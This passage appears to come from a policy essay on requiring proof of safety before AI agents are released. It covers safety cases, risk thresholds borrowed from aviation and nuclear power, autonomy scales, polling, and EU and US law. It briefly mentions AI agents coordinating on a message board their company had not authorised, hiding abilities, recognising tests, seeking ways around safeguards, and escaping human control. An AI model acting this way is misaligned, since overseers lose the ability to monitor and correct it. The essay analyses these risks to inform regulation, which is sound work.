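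If a safety case costs $5 million, it takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts such fixed costs with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does. It also says that the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former US agency, never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

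The board controlled routes and fares, and it could refuse newcomers whether or not they had failed a safety test. This makes the precedent a good warning against letting a regulator decide whether the market needs another competitor, but weaker evidence about the effects of safety standards.

Liability is also a poor substitute when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. A developer worth $1 billion can lose no more from a $100 billion accident than from a $1 billion one.

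A rule limited to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, since few of them train such models. Townhall names Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit last year, as the competitor most exposed to an approval process. Meta could easily pay for audits, but it would have difficulty with its open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the safeguards a regulator approved.

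Sacks's objection is stronger against a rule that covers every autonomous agent, because a small business can build one by putting a scaffold around someone else's model. Requiring a full safety case for each agent would favour companies with large legal departments. But exempting all small developers would leave a gap, since safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and customise. The evidence required could instead depend on what the agent can do and what it can access. An invoice agent behind a verified payment gate would then need much less evidence than an agent with open internet access.

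Large companies also disagree about regulation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The article also reports that Sacks's venture firm has stakes in many AI start-ups. Supporters and opponents of the rule can both have financial motives, so those motives are a poor guide to whether it would work.

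Sacks also argues that companies that say AI is too dangerous can slow down without a law. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", arguing that they dominate the frontier and already face liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. A voluntary pause would avoid the cost of a new regulator, but it would last only as long as both companies thought they could sustain it.

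Companies' expertise could be a less obvious source of capture. In a debate that Chalfant (2026) collected for *Debatable*, on the news site Semafor, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security said that governments often do not know what questions to ask about AI. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project replied, in effect, that companies should provide information but not write the rules. Putting the burden of proof on developers makes this kind of capture harder to manage, because the companies then produce the evidence too.

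### How likely would a catastrophe have to be?

The earlier test for delay can be rearranged to show how likely a catastrophe has to be. If *L* is again the loss, *D* the cost of waiting and *f* the fraction of the risk that the delay removes, the break-even probability is

*p* = *D* / (*f* × *L*).

This comparison assumes the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and it measures the harm from waiting in lives too. About 62 million people die each year. The table shows how likely the catastrophe must be to justify a one-year delay, depending on what share of those deaths the withheld AI would have prevented.

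| Share of the year's deaths that AI would have prevented | Delay removes half the risk | Delay removes a tenth | Delay removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.015 per cent | 0.076 per cent | 0.76 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.15 per cent | 0.76 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 76 per cent |

The break-even probability ranges from about one in 6,600 to three in four. Every figure would be lower if the calculation included future generations and higher if it included lost income. If a delay gave the lead to less careful developers, *f* could be zero or negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the delay.

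People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2025 Sacks accepted that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. Czerniawski recalls that in 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, which now looks primitive. That false alarm did little harm, since OpenAI released the model nine months later, but it shows that developers can overestimate a danger. On the other side, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing very capable AI, wrote that AI developers believe the technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks disaster is more likely than not unless companies slow down when their models are around human level.

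The amount of risk a delay would remove is just as uncertain. Bostrom expects most of the benefit of a delay to come soon after a sufficiently capable system exists. Wiblin also wants extra time at a late stage, so that companies can test their models and check the work those models are doing. The AI Futures Project, a research group, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long makes sense only if the world keeps getting safer or better prepared in the later years. Czerniawski thinks safety engineering can advance alongside capabilities, which implies that slowing down would add little.

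Bostrom sees the most harm in waiting because he expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths from disease and ageing. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as slow, which suggests that waiting would do less harm, at least for the first few years. Sacks is more worried that China would overtake the United States, a risk that depends on whether other countries adopt the same rule.

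In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is a reason not to leave the decision to the people building the technology, even if they face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else.

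The answer can also differ between agents. A bug-fixing agent that can access only a copy of the shop's code has a negligible chance of causing a global catastrophe, so even a small benefit justifies using it. Withholding is easier to defend for agents that could escape human control or help build more powerful successors, provided the delay would lead to useful safety work.

### What the public says

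Americans tend to support requiring proof of safety when pollsters ask, but their answers depend on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate control". When asked to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent no regulation.

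Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the same ban, by 66 per cent to 21 per cent. Many people who prefer a ban to no rules would therefore accept something milder. Respondents also preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a lighter approach, by 68 per cent to 20 per cent.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closer to asking about autonomous agents. It described "Expert-level AI" to 2,000 US adults as autonomous systems that "independently pursue complex goals" and perform as well as skilled human experts. It found that 56 per cent thought such AI should never be developed, or only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, the figure was 64 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarised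 the results as opposition to human-level AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", which does not clearly separate support for a conditional rule from support for a permanent ban.

The respondents also saw benefits in AI. In the same survey, 83 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Those who knew most about AI's abilities were more concerned than those who knew least: 72 per cent of them regarded systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways as a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 56 per cent of those who knew least.

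Other polls have found broad support for cautious measures that fall short of requiring proof of safety. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80 per cent of voters said regulation should prioritise protecting public interests, and 19 per cent said it should prioritise promoting innovation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development.

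Polls can measure how much risk voters will accept, but not how likely a catastrophe is or how much a delay would reduce the danger. The questions about proof of safety mostly concerned future systems, so the answers are weak evidence that voters support withholding the agents businesses use now.

Public opinion matters more if, as Haggstrom argues, a gamble with everyone's life requires consent. A majority against going ahead would then be a reason to wait even if Bostrom's calculation were correct. But these polls covered only Americans, and Haggstrom requires consent from a majority of the world's people.

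## How could the standard be written?

The voters in these polls did not have to say which AI systems they meant, what a company would have to demonstrate, or how much risk could remain. A law would have to specify all three, and each choice can make the rule much stricter or weaker, to the point of banning the systems or barely restricting them.

### Drawing a line around agents

Mitchell and colleagues draw the line by autonomy, on a scale with five levels. At the first level, a model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take, in what order and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

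They argue that risk rises with each level because people give up more control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting strangers by leaving out any function that would allow this. An agent at the top level can write that function itself. Steps that look safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful.

Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing product claims, surveys and news reports with a list of values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They did not count accidents at each level, and they found that some benefits also grow with autonomy. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for requiring human approval of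 irreversible decisions, but a weaker one for drawing the line at writing code, because a model that decided only whether to launch missiles would be on the second-lowest level of the scale.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines the term differently, calling AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. The web shop's bug-fixing agent writes code to reach a goal its owner gave it, so it is fully autonomous under the earlier definition but not under this one. A law that banned "fully autonomous AI" without defining it would leave the courts to choose between the definitions.

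The standard could also limit how long an agent can act alone. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) reasons that developers can exclude any obviously dangerous action, and that a few harmless actions in a row are not much riskier than one, but that nobody can be sure thousands or millions of actions chosen to reach a goal are safe. The limit would therefore rise with experience. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk, developers may let the agent take *T* actions before a person steps in. They would give the regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences.

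A standard based on an agent's actions would be more practical than one based on their effects, because developers can count the actions but nobody can observe everything they might affect. However, the evidence would be harder to collect than it might seem. An agent with 20 possible commands can combine them in 3.2 million ways over five steps and in about 10 trillion ways over ten, so developers could test only a tiny sample of the sequences.

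Counting actions is also difficult for a coding agent, because one command can start a program that does a thousand things. Osogami considers an agent not ready for deployment if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Taken literally, this rule would withhold most coding agents before any actions were counted. Osogami would also count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. OpenAI's agents shared work on a message board that the company had not authorised, so counting each agent's actions separately would have understated what they were doing together.

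Cohen and colleagues would apply the standard to long-term planning agents. This category most closely matches the danger they describe, but there is no agreed test of whether an agent plans better than people over long periods, and an agent might hide the ability. Osogami points out that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific criterion for recognising a dangerous planner, the amount of computing power used to train it.

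Training cost is at least easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text, this gives

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. But the figure leaves out the tools an agent has and the computing it does while working, which Osogami considers the source of much of its reasoning ability. A revenue limit is even easier to check, but it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance more than the danger of its products.

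### Three agents on either side of the line

Suppose that a coding agent built on a leading model runs 2,000 commands overnight to repair the web shop's software. A trading agent built on a small specialised model places 50,000 orders a day for an investment fund, and can only place and cancel orders. A customer has used 50 lines of code to connect a leading chatbot to an email account and a command line. The table shows how each dividing line would apply to these three systems, with an illustrative limit of 100 unsupervised actions.

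| Where the law draws the line | Coding agent | Trading agent | Chatbot with a user's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| It writes and runs new code | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| It sets its own objectives without oversight | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| It takes more than 100 actions unsupervised | Covered | Covered within minutes | Covered if the loop runs long enough |
| It plans better than people over long periods | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
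| Its model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train | Covered | Not covered | Covered even without the scaffold |
| Its developer's revenue is above a limit | Covered if a large company built it | Depends on whether the fund is the developer | Depends on whether the user is the developer |

Most of the lines would exclude the trading agent, although it could lose a lot of money quickly. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Financial regulators already have rules for such programs, and a trading agent that can only place orders is unlikely to escape human control. A law aimed at catastrophes could reasonably leave it out, but a limit on the number of actions would include it, along with a lot of other ordinary automation.

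The scaffolded chatbot is harder to write a standard for, because one company trained the model and its customer built the agent. If the law covers only finished agents, the company can sell the model freely and leave the customer with a duty the customer cannot meet. If the law covers every model someone could turn into an agent, it covers nearly all chatbots.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using training cost only as a first filter to decide which models need closer review. A law could combine this filter with a test based on what the model can access. The model's developer would have to show what happens when users add common scaffolds, and whoever connects the model to bank accounts or live servers would have to show that those connections are safe. Each party would then be responsible for what it can control, though the law would need a simple exemption for people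 who connect a chatbot to their own calendar.

### Why the developer would supply the evidence

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, argues that powerful new systems can no longer be considered "safe unless proven unsafe". Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. They reason that testing can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They add that governments may be unable to hire enough experts quickly, whereas developers already know their own systems well.

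They also think people who disagree about the future of AI could accept this rule. It is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do much, so if AI stops improving, developers will have little to prove.

Developers know their systems but have a strong interest in having them judged safe, so Bengio and colleagues want governments to check what developers tell them. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts and outside auditors, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if their safety claims later turned out to be false. Without that expertise, a regulator might approve a safety case because it was well written.

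### A safety case for the bug-fixing agent

Suppose the developer of the web shop's coding agent wants approval for unsupervised repairs at night. With invented details, the main parts of the safety case might be:

- Claim: over the next six months, while repairing this shop's code with the listed tools, the agent will not expose customer records or interfere with anyone else's computers, and there is less than a one-in-1,000 chance that it will cost the shop more than £20,000.
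- Hazards: it could release a faulty repair, install a package that a criminal has tampered with, copy customer records or break into another system.
- Safeguards: it works on a copy of the shop that contains only invented customers, and it can reach only a list of approved packages on the internet. A separate program releases each repair to 1 per cent of customers first and restores the old version if payments fail.
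- Evidence: the agent repaired 5,000 planted faults, a programmer checked every change during a three-month trial, and hired testers spent two weeks trying to get out of the copy. The developer has also proved that the network filter allows only the approved addresses.
- Remaining doubts: planted faults may be easier than real ones, the agent may have recognised the trial as a test, and some errors, such as wrong tax records, might not appear for months.

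The developer still has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The copy contains no real customers' records and the agent has no route to the live database, so it could not copy those records even if it tried. The 5,000 repairs add nothing to this argument, but the claim about losses depends heavily on them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety case for leaving out this kind of reasoning. The safety case went straight from the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence.

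Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they reduce it. Using invented customers eliminates a hazard, while releasing repairs to 1 per cent of customers only makes it less severe. Someone must then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. British regulators often require that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the developer can stop adding safeguards once their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

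This principle works for a £20,000 loss but is difficult to apply to extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of extinction looks infinite even if its probability is negligible. They think "reasonably practicable" eases the problem, but if the benefit of another safeguard is infinite, no cost is ever disproportionate to it. The developer could then never stop adding safeguards, so someone still has to choose a probability that is low enough.

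### What current safety cases leave out

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and frontier AI companies began to include them in their policies about six decades later. UK AISI has since published outlines for specific arguments, such as that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks or that safeguards would control a model that tried to do harm.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think this research uses the name of the method without enough of its substance. Most of it concerns the decision to deploy a finished system, and the argument for safety is in effect that the developer could not find anything wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing its engines by firing birds into them is only one of many checks. For an AI agent, a full case would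 also cover the choice of training data, the rewards used in training and the plan for retiring the system.

The York researchers also describe two gaps that a law would have to fill. Developers have no agreed list of hazards to consider, and no industry standards from which to work out detailed requirements. Without these, a company can choose the hazards it knows how to handle. The result may be "paper safety", in which people produce a document to justify a decision they have already made. The researchers' own sample covers only two hazards, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. It illustrates the format and does not argue that any real product is safe.

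*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that AI agents have none of these. For example, the web shop's agent may install a tool that did not exist when its developer wrote the safety case. The study offers a reusable template that sorts the possible claims, arguments and evidence into types. The template would help a regulator compare companies, but it cannot supply missing evidence.

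Regulators will want more uniformity than safety engineers do. Feakins and colleagues object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed rules, since the method is meant to fit the argument to the system. But if each company chooses which hazards to consider and writes its own argument about them, two regulators could reach opposite decisions about the same agent, both with good reasons. A law could set a minimum list of hazards and let each company write its own arguments about them.

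### Numbers from aviation and nuclear power

The best-known numerical target comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *AC 25.1309-1B* calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The figure comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that those systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and divided the risk equally:

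10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The limit therefore applies to one kind of failure at a time. In a fleet that flew ten million hours a year, one kind of failure at the limit would happen about once a century, but 100 such kinds would together cause about one disaster a year. The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

Meeting the one-in-a-billion limit is not enough for the FAA, which also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, an agent and an AI monitor built on the same model would probably count as one safeguard. For some equipment, such as evacuation systems, the FAA accepts that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability and requires particular design features instead. Such requirements may be a better precedent for agents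 than the numerical limit. A regulator could require isolation, spending limits and an off-switch without knowing exactly how likely a disaster was.

American nuclear regulators based their safety goals on the risks that people already bear. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, by Travers (2000), a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out goals that date from 1986. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer. If the ordinary risk of dying in an accident is one in 2,000 a year, a reactor may add at most one in two million.

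The commission's staff also use the figure that Wasil and colleagues cite, a core-damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Travers described the safety goals as something to strive for, not limits, and recommended keeping the core-damage figure as a supporting objective. British regulators do use an upper limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator would normally have to keep reducing the risk as long as the cost was reasonable.

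### Few numbers for AI

No comparable figure for AI has wide support. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. These thresholds often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework zero on whether it states its tolerated risks fully in numbers.

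In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and concludes that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If these are also yearly figures, they average 8 to 82 deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, not counting future generations.

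Russell's starting point is a thousand times stricter than the American figure for core damage, so the comparison with nuclear power supports the general idea better than it supports the exact number. Even a much looser limit would be far below some company leaders' estimates of the risk. According to the same article, Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, and Google's Sundar Pichai puts it at 10 per cent. Such estimates are personal guesses, and most do not specify a time period.

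Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. Aviation already does this, and allows a failure that injures a few people to be a hundred times more likely than a catastrophic one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) suggest a common unit for harm from misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

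Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of one kind a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new agent raises the success rate to 3 per cent and the number of attempts to 12,000, the expected harm rises to $360 million, so the agent adds $160 million a year. A government could then decide how much added harm to allow, and could compare companies even if they describe their models' abilities differently.

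Anterola and colleagues stress that the values in their cyber model are illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose any numerical limit for biological weapons. The method also works better for criminals than for misaligned agents, because nobody knows how many "attempts" to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown.

### One in a million of what?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and each takes 1,000 actions a day, for a total of ten million. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the company can expect ten seriously harmful actions a day and still comply with a limit of one in a million per action.

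The same number gives very different rules if the law attaches it to something else:

| The limit is one in a million for | Harmful actions it allows the company |
|---|---|
| each action | 3,650 a year |
| each copy of the agent in a year | one a century |
| all the copies together in a year | one in a million years |

A limit for each action can also be manipulated. If an agent writes a file in ten pieces instead of one, it takes ten times as many actions, so the limit allows ten times as much harm per file. A limit for each copy depends on what counts as a copy, which is unclear when one program starts and stops thousands of them in an hour. A yearly limit for the whole company is the hardest to manipulate and comes closest to what the public cares about. But it allows less harm per customer as the business grows, and a company could avoid it by splitting in two.

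The standard could also either limit each hazard separately or set one limit for all of them combined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how American regulators made this change for rocket launches. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total hardly changed, but a company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas. A combined limit for agents would likewise let a developer accept more faulty repairs if it reduced data leaks, which is sensible only if the law weighs the two harms correctly.

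A law also has to specify which period and which effects count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that 12 months would suit companies' planning, but points out that a biological weapon may take years to develop and would then fall outside the limit. It also gives the example of a rule that counts direct harm to users and harm by criminals, but not job losses caused by AI.

### Why nobody can measure such small risks

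To check a limit of one in a million per action, the company with 10,000 copies would need about three million harmless actions by the usual rule for clean records. Its agents complete that many in just over seven hours. The check would work only if the company noticed every harmful action and the actions were independent. Checking a limit of one in a million for each copy per year would require about 1.1 trillion harmless actions, which would take 300 years at the same rate.

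Aircraft makers calculate risk from the failure rates of parts, such as pumps and sensors, which they can test separately, rather than by flying for a billion hours. A trained network has no parts with known failure rates. Copies of a network also tend to fail together because they have the same weaknesses. The FAA's definition of the outside events that can affect an aircraft also leaves out sabotage. An agent that looks for a way around its safeguards is more like a saboteur than a worn pump, so a calculation based on random failures could greatly underestimate the risk.

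Estimates based on expert judgement have their own problems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that experts have few past incidents to draw on and a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and that companies know their models while governments know more about potential attackers. Even the current level of harm can be uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion a year for the cost of cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion.

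A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to split the estimate among several assessors, so that nobody knows which answer would get the product approved. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that a model helps an attacker come up with the idea, another the chance that it helps them obtain the materials, and so on.

For now, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. The estimates could help to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, or a company could be required to notify the regulator when an estimate is too high. This is a sound way to use poor estimates, but it means that a law cannot yet define "safe" by a probability alone.

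### Proven, convincing, reasonable or agreed

If the law cannot rely on a number, its strictness will depend on its wording and on who interprets it. If "proven" means mathematically proven, a computer can check the proof once people have agreed on what to prove. If "proven" has its everyday meaning, a regulator or court will have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a cautious official could always ask for more.

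Bengio's phrase from July 2023, "convincingly safe", explicitly makes the test the opinion of whoever judges the system. Aviation shows that this can work. The FAA asks for "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic failure is not expected during the life of all aircraft of the type, and its own engineers judge the calculations together with the design. Those engineers have decades of flights and accident investigations to learn from. A new AI regulator would have few comparable cases, so much would depend on whom it hired. Russell's proposal that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems meet the standard sounds more demanding, but it also leaves the judgement to officials.

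"Reasonable assurance" is milder, since it openly accepts some risk. American nuclear regulators have used the phrase for decades without giving it a number. Travers explains that the underlying law does not precisely define "adequate protection" either, and that the staff wanted more experience before trying to quantify it. The phrase gets its meaning from detailed rules on design, construction, operation and maintenance. An AI law that used the phrase without such rules would give little guidance, and companies and officials might spend years in court over what was reasonable.

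The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. No single official would decide, which protects the standard from a weak or captured regulator. But the letter does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. A government could ask a body such as the UN's scientific panel to judge whether consensus exists, or survey scientists and require, say, 80 per cent to agree.

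A company can prepare a safety case for its own agent, but it cannot produce a consensus by itself, and a committed minority could block one for reasons unrelated to that agent. Since experts now disagree widely about the danger, the standard amounts to a ban for the foreseeable future. Requiring consensus may suit superintelligence, where the signatories want to stop a whole line of development, but it would be a clumsy way to decide whether a shop can use a bug-fixing agent.

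### When approval would lapse

Each standard would also need a rule for changes made after approval. When aircraft makers modify an approved design, the FAA requires them at least to evaluate how the change affects the original safety assessment. They may find that the assessment still applies, or they may have to produce new evidence.

Agents change often: a developer may retrain the model, rewrite the scaffold or add a tool, and a user may connect the agent to a new account without telling anyone. If every change cancelled an agent's approval, developers would hesitate to repair faults. But if approval lasted until something went wrong, a company could get a weak model approved and replace it piece by piece with a dangerous one.

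An approval based on a safety case could list the facts on which each claim depends, and lapse for any claim whose supporting facts have changed. A new model would invalidate the results of the 5,000 planted faults, because they came from the old one, but not the proof about the network filter. If the owner let the agent see real customer records, approval would lapse for the claim about their exposure, even if the model stayed the same.

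Small changes can still add up, so the approval would also need an expiry date, after which the developer would have to make the whole case again. Six months might suit an agent on a leading model, while an invoice agent behind a verified payment gate could safely have longer. Expiry would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people already had, so a regulator would have to judge such a model before release, assuming that people will retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into an agent.

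## What do laws, draft laws and company promises require before release?

As of December 2026, no law in Europe or the United States requires developers to show that an AI agent is safe before they release it. Europe and California require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report on the risks, but a developer can still release a model if its tests are inconclusive. Most bills before the US Congress would let the government stop a model only if it can show that the model is dangerous.

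When little is known about a model, where a rule puts the burden of proof determines whether the model goes on sale or stays in the laboratory.

Nearly all of these rules apply to large models rather than to agents specifically. They would affect the web shop's bug-fixing agent only through the company that trained its model.

### Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but has to substantiate the argument. The developer bears the burden of proof on this one question, but the answer only determines which duties apply. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need anyone's approval to put the model on sale.

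The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, and can require the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Where necessary, it can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find the grounds for using these powers.

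A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is stricter than the Act. Developers who sign it commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to explain their reasoning to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code makes the developer responsible for showing that the risks are acceptable, but it also lets the developer be the first to judge whether they are.

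The Act may not cover what happens before release. It exempts research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use, so the text gives some support to both readings. If those lawyers are right, the Act does not apply to an unreleased agent until its developer decides to sell it.

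### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its assessment or ignores its own framework, but the law does not forbid releasing a model whose safety the assessment leaves in doubt.

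Because each company writes its own framework, it can also decide how much to promise. The blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. He worries that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with faster incident reporting and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition. Even under the original version, the state would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable.

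### How Washington withheld two models

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the order too weak and wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

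That same month, the government withheld two Anthropic models without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models at the time. They returned on 1 July. The sponsors of a later bill said the department had acted because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

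For those 19 days the models were off the market by default, as they would be under Bengio's rule. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and American export law exempts decisions like the department's from the ordinary court review of government agencies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer cannot plan its safety research around a standard it has not seen, so this form of withholding loses one of the main benefits Bengio expected from placing the burden on companies.

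### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later training, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every developer of such a model publishes a report on it before or at release.
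- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, hires an outside auditor each year and reports on the risks of internal use every three months.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it also hires a licensed verification organisation, which judges at least every six months whether the safeguards are adequate.

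Breaking these rules can cost $1 million a day.

Safeguards are adequate under the bill if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much looser than requiring the model to be safe. Suppose a company expects benefits worth $100 billion from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would fail under Bengio's position that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and under almost any of the limits used for aircraft or reactors.

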